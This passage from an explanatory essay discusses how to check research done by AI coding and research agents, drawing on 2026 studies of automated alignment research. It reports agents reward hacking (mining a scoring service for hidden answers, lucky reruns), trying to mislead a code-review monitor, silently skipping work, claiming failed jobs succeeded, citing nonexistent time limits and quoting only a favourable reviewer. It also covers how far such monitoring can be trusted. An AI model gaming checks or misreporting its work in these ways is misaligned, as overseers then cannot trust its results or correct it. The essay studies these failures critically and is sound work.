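Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. In one case, a line of the old program checked a condition and updated a list at the same time. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users run, and the update was removed with it. In another, an agent left a placeholder where a size limit belonged. This cut the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

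After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed the problems it found. It also set up a program that constantly feeds generated input to parts of Bun, which led to about 15 more fixes. By July, the new version no longer had 128 bugs from the old one.

GitHub replaced the software behind its Copilot coding agent more gradually. Agents wrote most of the new code, more than 800,000 lines of it, in about 14.5 weeks. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all of it. The team combined automated tests with human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). It also migrated one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the migration, so it could find a fault soon after the change that caused it.

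The release count comes from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), which argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification. It adds that agents miss the old program's hidden behaviour. A test suite has the same weakness, because it checks only behaviour that somebody thought to test.

When an agent rewrites an alignment team's evaluation code to run faster, the team can save a few thousand chatbot replies, score them with both the old and the new code, and compare the scores reply by reply. Comparing only the averages could miss errors that cancel out. The comparison would not reveal a fault that the agent copied from the old code.

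### Experiments with a known right answer

A new experiment has no old program to compare against, but parts of it may have a known answer. The baseline is usually the easiest part to check. If a published study found that the ordinary chatbot keeps 70% of its answers and the agent's code gives 63%, the researcher should look for the cause before she considers the new training method. In the earlier example, this check would have exposed the shorter reply limit, but not the leak or the skipped replies, which affected only the retrained chatbot.

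An agent can fail to reproduce a published result even when its code is sound. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), coding agents repeated a published social-science study. Most of the persistent mismatches that the researchers inspected arose because the study's paper and supplement left out details, such as how to handle a code for "no answer" in the income data. Without the original code, which contained these details, the agents made different reasonable choices, and sample sizes varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. Some of the published values were also inconsistent. A replication is therefore a much better reference when the original code is available.

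A researcher can also create data with a known answer. For the chatbot experiment, she could write 500 artificial replies for each chatbot, with 350 kept answers for one and 400 for the other. She should include some vague replies and some that are cut off, because the scoring code may mishandle them. The code should report exactly 70% and 80%. If it skips the vague replies, at least one of the percentages will be wrong.

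She should also run the finished code on data with no effect, and give such data to the agent itself. *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single sound test. This is the earlier problem of picking the best of many analyses, and it can happen even when the code has no bugs. Because a computer can repeat an agent's whole search, the paper could develop a correction for it. In simulations, the correction brought the false-finding rate close to 5%.

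Artificial replies cannot reveal a leak of test data, because they bypass training. For tasks with labelled answers, the researcher can add a known amount of noise instead. If she flips a random 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no task, a method that has never seen the test labels should score no more than about 80% on a large test set. A score of 95% would mean the test labels had probably leaked. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* used data with known noise levels to check AI research systems for specific leaks, and found none of these in one system, The AI Scientist v2.

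Some alignment experiments have no earlier result to reproduce. One example is a test of whether a new model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. A researcher can use artificial data to check that the code counts such differences correctly, but not whether the test situations seemed realistic to the model. To judge that, she has to read some of the model's transcripts herself.

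## Experiments that are scored by a number

When an experiment produces a single score, an agent can run it hundreds of times and keep whatever raises the score. Agents did this in the two 2026 Anthropic studies mentioned earlier and outscored human researchers. Readers have to work out how much of the increase comes from a better method and how much from luck, shortcuts or a badly chosen score.

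### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is from April. It concerns how to train an AI system using judgements that are worse than the ones it could make itself, a problem people will face if AI systems become more capable than they are. The study used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the more capable system. The small model, the teacher, labelled examples, for instance by picking which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The larger model, the student, had to learn from those labels even though some were wrong.

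The score in this study is the performance gap recovered. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the examples right, and the student would get 80% right if it trained on correct labels, so the gap is 20 points. If the student gets 65% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, and the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

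Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, that increase would take the student from 64.6% to 79.4%. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and the agents shared their findings and code. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

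The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only 112 hours. The result is good evidence of what $18,000 of automated search can find on this problem, but weaker evidence that agents have better ideas than people.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

The agents never saw the correct labels for the test examples, but they could send their predictions to a scoring service and get a score back as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this "essentially" turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose a method. A held-out test set would have been unavailable to the agents until they had finished.

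The researchers therefore tested two of the leading methods on new tasks, in which the student had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They adjusted only the methods' settings for each task. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

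The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on the guesses the student made before training, which were much weaker on code than on maths. Someone who understood the method could have predicted the failure without running it, which is a practical reason to find out how an agent's method works even when its score is high.

In a harder test, the researchers tried one method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, then combines the teacher's label with the student's own guess. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

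Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's own guesses was too crude. They may be right, but the result is also consistent with the method being suited only to small models. The trial also provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in the trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report lists its score on the original task as 0.78.

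### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a route that does not do what the score was meant to measure. The hacks were of four kinds:

- using accidental patterns in the data that happened to go with the right answer
- training with many random starting points and keeping the luckiest result
- using the scoring service to work out some of the hidden answers
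- on coding problems, running the code to see whether it worked, without using the teacher at all

The last one shows why the purpose of a score matters. The experiment was meant to show how to supervise a system when nobody can check the answers directly. Running code is a sensible way to find out whether it works, but a student that gets its answers this way could score close to 1 without showing anything about that kind of supervision.

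The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully. The researchers disqualified the hacked entries they detected and used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to hack.

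Testing on unfamiliar data did not necessarily expose the hacks either. The maths and coding tasks each had a second test set, with problems that were harder or came from a different source, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. A method that depends on an accidental pattern will pass both tests if the pattern appears in both sets. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

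Other teams have seen the same behaviour. A post titled *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, in which agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly. The researchers struggled to predict which runs would go wrong. Each run also produced about two hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and people who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

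### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), applied the lessons of the first. Its agents tried to train ten known kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, use about 30 minutes of computing time on it and get a score back.

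The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closes. If a model behaves well in 60% of test cases before training and 90% after, the method has closed 30 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks scored this way. The table shows, for each failure, how many methods the agents proposed in the main run and how the best one scored.

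| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
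| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

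The size of the gain varied a great deal. For sycophancy, 221 attempts left about three quarters of the gap open.

### What each safeguard blocks

Agents submitted predictions in the first study and a trained model in the second. A separate program then tested the model on questions the agents never saw and returned only overall scores. The second setup blocks memorisation of the test and makes it much harder to work out individual answers from the scores.

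The agents had to raise the geometric mean of their benchmark scores, which penalises methods that do well on one benchmark and fail on another. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is zero. A method that closes 50% of the gap on all three has a geometric mean of 50%. Using several benchmarks turned out to be important, because when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one, the result did not generalise.

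A model can also become safer by becoming useless, for instance by refusing every request. The researchers therefore tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following exact instructions, and disqualified any whose score fell clearly below the untrained model's.

This check was loose because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but drops in all ten suggest a real effect. The winning method for reward hacking, which closed 96% of the gap, also lowered the mathematics score by ten points. An agent searching for the highest score has no reason to stay far below the limit on losses, so it will tend to use up whatever loss the check allows. Lowering the tolerance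 to five points would take about 1,300 questions per test for a model that gets around 70% of them right.

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, why it might work and what data it would use. The system then froze the text. This prevents a researcher from seeing the results and then inventing a theory that predicts them, which is a common form of self-deception. An agent could still write 150 such papers and get lucky with one, but all 150 stay on record, so a reader can see how many attempts the agent made.

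Another Claude model read the code before it ran. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, which would leak the test into the training. It also rejected training data from Claude or any larger model. A small model that had copied Claude's answers might well behave better, but the improvement would come from Claude's earlier training, so it would show little about the new method. A second monitor compared the code with the frozen paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way, so that readers would not credit the gain to a technique the code never used.

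A method could still fit the quirks of the benchmarks whose scores the agents could see. To test for this, the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden for each failure, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it. On all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Some hidden benchmarks were more demanding than others. The prompt injection benchmark tested the agents' methods in a new setting where the model used tools. The power-seeking benchmark used other games from a collection that the agents were already optimising against, so it was less likely to expose a method that had adapted to the style of those games.

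Finally, the researchers used Petri, an auditing tool. One AI model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and a judge model scores the result. This was the cleanest test because no benchmark shared its scenarios and the researchers did not use its scores to choose among methods in the main study. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

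The audit has its own weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. Claude models had also designed the methods and checked the code. If these models share a blind spot, such as a form of flattery that none of them recognises, it could affect every stage.

An audit also stops being an independent test once agents optimise against it. In a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using the Petri score as its target. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, close to the released model's 72%. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, measured by the same score that guided the search. It also covers only ten failures, while production training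 has to deal with many others, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of that training.

### What the cheating monitor caught

After each run, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, to look for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some cases fell into more than one category.

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Keeping only the best of several scores introduces the selection bias described earlier. Ten cases involved training data made to resemble a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure. None of the 39 became a reported result.

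These numbers are reassuring about the main findings, but the 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. If the monitor missed half, the true rate would be nearly 5%. A team could estimate the miss rate by telling a few agents to cheat and counting how many the monitor catches, as described earlier for planted errors.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning. The monitor therefore depends on a tendency that future models may not have. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

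### The agents and 28 human researchers

To compare the agents with people, the researchers recruited 28 alignment researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and they proposed 30 methods covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven.

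However, the people could not revise their methods after seeing a score. A single fault, such as failing to improve one benchmark, reduces the geometric mean to zero, and an agent could fix such a fault on its next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The agents' number is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, as explained earlier. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

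Anthropic's summary includes a chart in which agents close 85% of the deception gap and human researchers close 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. Anthropic says on the same page that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. Depending on whether that means 20 percentage points or a fifth more, the best human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap. The agents still did better, but by much less than the chart suggests.

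The two best deception methods both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples.

The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human proposal, which is about 20 attempts at their rate of around 150 methods in 48 hours. So their advantage seems to come mostly from trying, measuring and revising, and less from better first ideas. Consistent with this, when the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, the two groups reached similar scores.

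This result still matters to teams deciding how to use agents, because an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding computing costs for training, while the human researchers received $150. If a problem has a trustworthy score, a team has little reason to have people do the searching.

### How much a rising score is worth

A researcher who knows only that an agent reported its score rising from 20% to 80% should conclude little more than that something raised the score. The agents in the first study found at least four ways to raise it without solving the problem.

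A hidden benchmark justifies much more confidence. In the second study, the leading method passed this test all ten times, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. But passing only required doing better than an untrained model, so a method could pass and still lose much of its apparent gain.

A higher benchmark score does not always mean better behaviour outside the benchmark. Audit results generally improved as benchmark scores rose. But when Chen and colleagues made agents look for more unusual methods, the new methods matched or beat the old ones on both the power-seeking and sycophancy benchmarks. In the audit, they did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

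The evidence is weakest for large commercial models. The first study's production trial found no clear gain, and the second study's follow-up on Opus 4.8 reported a score that the agent had been optimising. A method that has passed a hidden benchmark and an independent audit on small models is well worth trying on a large one, because little is lost if it fails. But passing those tests is not enough to support a claim that the method has made the large model honest.

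The second study's title has become more modest. The August title described automated researchers as able to "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. A later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Anthropic's summary gives no reason for the change, and the headline results are the same. The new title fits them better, since the original abstract had already limited its conclusion to well-characterised failures, those described clearly enough to build tests for.

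### Choosing what to measure

If agents can raise almost any score, the most important human decision is which score to give them. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a chatbot that drops correct answers when the user objects. The obvious measure is how often the chatbot keeps its answer, but the agent could get a perfect score by training it never to change its mind, even when the user is right. The researcher has to anticipate this and add a second benchmark in which the user's objections are correct.

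The post on the Arcadia Impact runs reports that the metrics often failed to capture the intent of the alignment question, and that the agents then misunderstood the purpose of the task.

Building a good measure can take more work than people expect. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's responses to check that the answer key was right and that bad responses showed the misbehaviour itself, not just confusion about the question. This catches a badly broken benchmark, but even if 25 answers in the key are correct, more than 10% of the rest could be wrong. An agent that closes nearly the whole gap may be learning some of those errors.

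The researcher also has to decide what the agents must not make worse. The second study protected only knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so a method that made a model worse at translation, for example, would have passed. It helps to ask what the laziest or most harmful way to get a high score would be, and to test for it. Judging by the first study, she won't think of everything, so she should keep at least one test hidden from the agents and read how the winning method works before she uses it.

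Some failures have no benchmark score. They may be too new for anyone to have built a benchmark, or so rare that a test of a few hundred questions would miss them. Others might appear only after an agent has worked for days. In the second study, each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could make 150. If an attempt takes a week, a team will have only a few results to choose from and will have to judge much of the research by its reasoning.

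## Open-ended research projects and the reports AI agents write about them

In an open-ended project, an agent chooses the data and the experiments, decides what to conclude, and describes all of this in a report. The work may produce thousands of pages of logs, so most people read only the report. They have to judge whether the agent did the work it describes and whether that work answers the question.

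### Two papers graded by the people who asked the questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look up the findings, because neither paper was public yet. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6, as if reviewing it for a conference.

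The first question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by editing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The second, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his co-authors, concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records, and become less accurate when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes, without access to the correct answers for the new data.

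Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use and separate credits for computing. It could start subagents, which are copies of the model that each take on part of the job. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents completed the engineering without help. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 and the alarm paper 1.

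### Why the reviewers rejected them

In the alarm project, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach. It wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model give no advantage. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. He agreed that the signals the agent tried don't work, but their failure is only weak evidence about signals it didn't try.

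The paper also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's outputs. Nguyen found it to be nearly the same as existing methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on data the agent had altered artificially and 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. It picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "formal", and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. But a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if little else about it changes. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure "potentially circular".

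Both projects produced minor results that interested the reviewers. For example, training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which Africa had not expected. A team can therefore reject an agent's paper and still find a result in it worth following up.

Neither agent seems to have faked its results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, and Nguyen praised the alarm paper's honesty about its limitations. But its agent still drew too strong a conclusion. The personality paper had so many qualifications that Africa found it hard to tell what the agent had done.

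### What the agents did with criticism

Each agent could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. Over fifteen rounds, the subagents never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. One pointed out that a null result from six hand-designed statistics did not rule out an advantage, which was Nguyen's main complaint.

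The agents mostly responded to objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The serious objections came in long lists alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. One stopped seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

One outside tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports. A reader told that an outside reviewer liked a paper should therefore ask to see every review the agent received.

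Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days for comparison. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

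The detailed logs are more convincing evidence of the failures than the two scores alone. When the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the new agent did use real changes in data, but it again ran experiments too small to answer the question. It used up its whole model budget in just over two days.

Models have improved since then. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. However, the agents in the two projects failed at choosing data and knowing when to start again. Both are hard to verify, so it isn't clear how much of that improvement carries over to them.

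### Overselling and unreported gaps

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote its April 2026 post on misalignment in everyday use, describes much less honest reports. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, which was to reproduce a published result and test some extensions. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On another occasion, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, received error messages showing that it had failed, and reported that the job was done.

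He also asked the agent to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, the agent presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility".

In Greenblatt's experience, agents most often skip the trickier parts of a task, where it isn't obvious whether they have finished, so the gaps are likely to be where a reader would have the most trouble noticing them. Agents also stopped early and cited time limits that did not exist.

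Direct questions helped Greenblatt find problems. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. One agent built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. It showed him a neat sample of them without comment, but identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether it noticed any issues. Such questions can also cause false alarms. In one case, an agent repeatedly asked him which problem he was hinting at when there wasn't one.

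This account is based mostly on one researcher's use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though he also drew on what others told him. He often gave the models very difficult tasks and let them run unsupervised for a long time, and he expects fewer problems in ordinary coding. He mainly blames the training incentives described earlier, and does not think the agents were carrying out a hidden plan.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. His forecast applies to tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

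### Evidence since April

The later evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. Much of it comes from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June card that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a large drop, but code is easier to check than most research.

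The same card also describes failures in real use inside the company. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the card covers 886 sessions and recurring problems such as skipping checks that take almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

Newer models still stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, more often at low and medium effort settings. It typically lists what remains, offers to continue, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. An agent that lists its unfinished work wastes some of the reader's time, but it doesn't mislead her as Greenblatt's agents did. Kowalski's *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (2026) reports, citing a system card, that Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The effect on trust depends on whether the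 model admitted this.

One reply to Redwood Research's post supports Greenblatt's account. It reports that agents in AI Village, a public experiment with groups of AI agents, cheated in a hacking challenge by marking the tasks as completed.

Good results on a system card may not carry over to a team's own projects. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than their cards had led him to expect. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed signs that this awareness had influenced a choice, but that the card gives little information about how the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

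### Whether an agent's stated confidence helps

Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job. The agents in the two research projects were more critical of themselves when they had to review their papers, but still too generous. They mostly chose "weak reject", while the experts chose "reject" and "strong reject". Because neither paper was good, the study cannot show whether the agents would have recognised a good one.

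Even calibrated confidence doesn't help a reader decide what to check if it is the same for every result. Suppose ten of an agent's 100 results are wrong. If the agent gives each result a 90% chance of being right, the reader can't tell which ones to check. If it gives 80 results a 100% chance and the other 20 a 50% chance, and all ten errors are among those 20, she can find every error by checking just those 20.

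Kirgis and colleagues report from separate benchmark tests that current models succeed more often than earlier ones but are still poor at telling their own successes from their failures.

A reader also needs to know how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. The first answers 20 of the remaining 40 wrongly and declines the other 20, so its guessing rate is 50% and 75% of its answers are right. The second has a guessing rate of 5%, so it gives only two wrong answers and 97% of its answers are right.

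The guessing rate is only useful alongside the number of correct answers, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The questions are also about facts, and a model that declines to guess a date may still be too sure that its experiment worked.

Developers' published figures can be hard to interpret. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test of false answers and omits the number of questions. A reader cannot calculate the margin of error without that number.

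For now, an agent's overall confidence in its report deserves little weight. A team learns more by asking the agent for a probability for each main claim and recording which claims are right. After several dozen checks, the team can see whether the low-confidence claims turn out to be wrong more often.

### What a reader needs in order to check a report

A reader who wants to check a report needs five things from the project.

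- **The code** shows what the agent computed. Nguyen could not tell which detector had produced one of the alarm paper's tables, because the main text and the appendix described different ones.
- **The random seeds** are numbers that fix the random choices in a run. With the same seed, a reader can try to reproduce the original result. With a new one, she can find out whether it depended on luck.
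- **The full logs** include failed attempts and error messages that the agent left out of its report.
- **The selection rule** explains how many versions the agent tried and how it chose which to report.
- **A record of human intervention** shows which decisions people made, so that a reader doesn't credit them to the agent.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record of 24 systems that carry out research, mostly in AI. About 20 had public code, but only nine had public seeds or logs, which are needed to reproduce a run. Only nine had a documented method for checking that their findings were new. The sample is small, and the survey's coders agreed less about novelty checks than about which materials were public, so the novelty figure is less certain.

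*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives an unusually full account of human involvement. Ganesan's system searches for better solutions to problems whose answers a program or data can check. In most of the projects, he chose the problem, wrote the checking program and updated the agents' notes after each session with what they had already measured. He reports that his own changes to the system were decisive for several results. In its three fully autonomous runs, the system only tied existing records, so a reader who didn't know about his involvement might expect too much of the system working alone. Ganesan also lists the problems on which the system made no progress, which lets readers see how selective the successes are.

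### What happens when someone reruns the work

Nobody seems to have published a study that repeats a sample of AI-run research projects from scratch, so nobody knows what share of their findings would hold up. The closest evidence comes from retests of particular methods, such as those in Anthropic's first study, which had mixed results.

Checks within projects do find errors. In the two open-ended projects, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. This may be one reason the final papers were more honest than the reports Greenblatt received.

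Rerunning a project's code is a weaker test than repeating the project. One of the agents' repositories had a single script to reproduce every result in the paper. Running such a script can confirm that the numbers came from the code, but it also repeats any bad choice of data.

Independent checks can also miss a basic mistake. In one of Ganesan's autonomous runs, an agent wrote a score with its direction reversed. The system tested the checking program on known cases, had another agent try to fool that program, and had a third agent check the final solution without seeing the program. None of these steps caught the mistake.

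A team can estimate how often its agent's conclusions hold up by choosing 20 finished projects at random and having someone repeat each one from the original question, without reading the agent's report. If 16 hold up, the best estimate is 80%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The choice has to be random because picking projects that already look suspicious would make the estimate too low.

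### Five questions for a one-paragraph summary

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reminder makes a coding agent more likely to admit that it has left work unfinished. She asks an AI research agent to run the experiment and receives this invented summary:

> We tested a one-line reminder on 200 unfinished tasks. The share of reports that disclosed the missing work rose from 50% to 68%. The effect was consistent across random seeds. The reminder is a simple and robust way to make agents honest about their work.

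She starts with the question that takes least time, because the answer may make the others unnecessary.

1. *What did the agent leave out?* She compares the summary with her instructions and asks the agent directly. She had requested two models, and some finished tasks as well as unfinished ones. The agent admits that it used one model and no finished tasks. Without finished tasks, a coding agent that always claimed to have left something undone would get a perfect score. She could send the work back now, but decides to see whether the main effect is real first.

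2. *Do the files support each claim?* The logs show 100 disclosures in 200 runs without the reminder and 136 in 200 runs with it, so both percentages are correct. But the agent used only one seed, so it had no basis for claiming that the effect was consistent across seeds.

3. *How did the agent choose this result?* It tried ten wordings of the reminder and reported the best. If all ten worked equally well, luck alone could raise the top score by about five points. She has the agent test the winning wording on 200 new tasks, with a new seed. Disclosure is now 51% without the reminder and 61% with it. The gain has fallen from 18 points to ten, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

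4. *What did people change along the way?* After seeing the first results, a colleague had told the agent to count vague remarks, such as "further testing may help", as disclosures. Under the original rule, the new runs give 44% without the reminder and 47% with it. Most of the remaining gain came from vague remarks.

5. *What conclusion does the evidence support?* On one model, the reminder probably led to more vague remarks about possible problems. A rise of three points in clear admissions could easily be chance. The result may justify a larger test that includes finished tasks, but it gives her no reason to believe that the reminder makes agents honest.

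## Ideas and arguments that no test or proof can settle

The researcher who doubted the reminder experiment could open the logs and test the winning wording again. Suppose she instead asks an agent whether a model that reports its unfinished coding work will also report its harmful mistakes when it runs a whole research programme. The agent returns four pages of careful argument. No file can confirm the answer, and her team must decide whether to let the model run a programme before they can see how it behaves in that role, so for now she can only read the argument and think it through.

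### Three ways of judging research

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In the simplest case, they check whether a number improved. Much capabilities research works this way, and so does some alignment research, such as training a model to score lower on a test of sycophancy.

The work he calls normal science takes more interpretation, but further experiments can check the interpretation. One of his alignment examples is the finding that language models trained on insecure code became notably misaligned. A researcher who thinks she knows why can predict which other training data would have the same effect, then test that prediction.

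Conceptual research is work that people have to judge by thinking and arguing, because neither experiments nor formal methods can check it before they need to rely on it. Carlsmith's examples include Google DeepMind's overall approach to the safety of advanced AI and early proposals for debate between AI systems. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because mathematics and observation could test it. A forecast can count even though events will eventually prove it right or wrong, because people have to make their decision before then.

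Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research because people have a poor record of judging it. Physicists and biologists have often reached agreement, which he attributes to experiments and mathematics, while philosophers, futurists and political thinkers still disagree. This disagreement makes any one expert's approval less reliable. If experts split 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, at least 40% of them are wrong, so an agent trained to win their approval would be trained partly on wrong verdicts.

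He has some reasons for hope. Philosophers often agree that an argument is good or an objection forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusion. In 2025 he already found AI systems decent at philosophy, and this kind of work doesn't have to wait for experiments. But two excellent papers can reach opposite conclusions, and a team deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know which conclusion is right.

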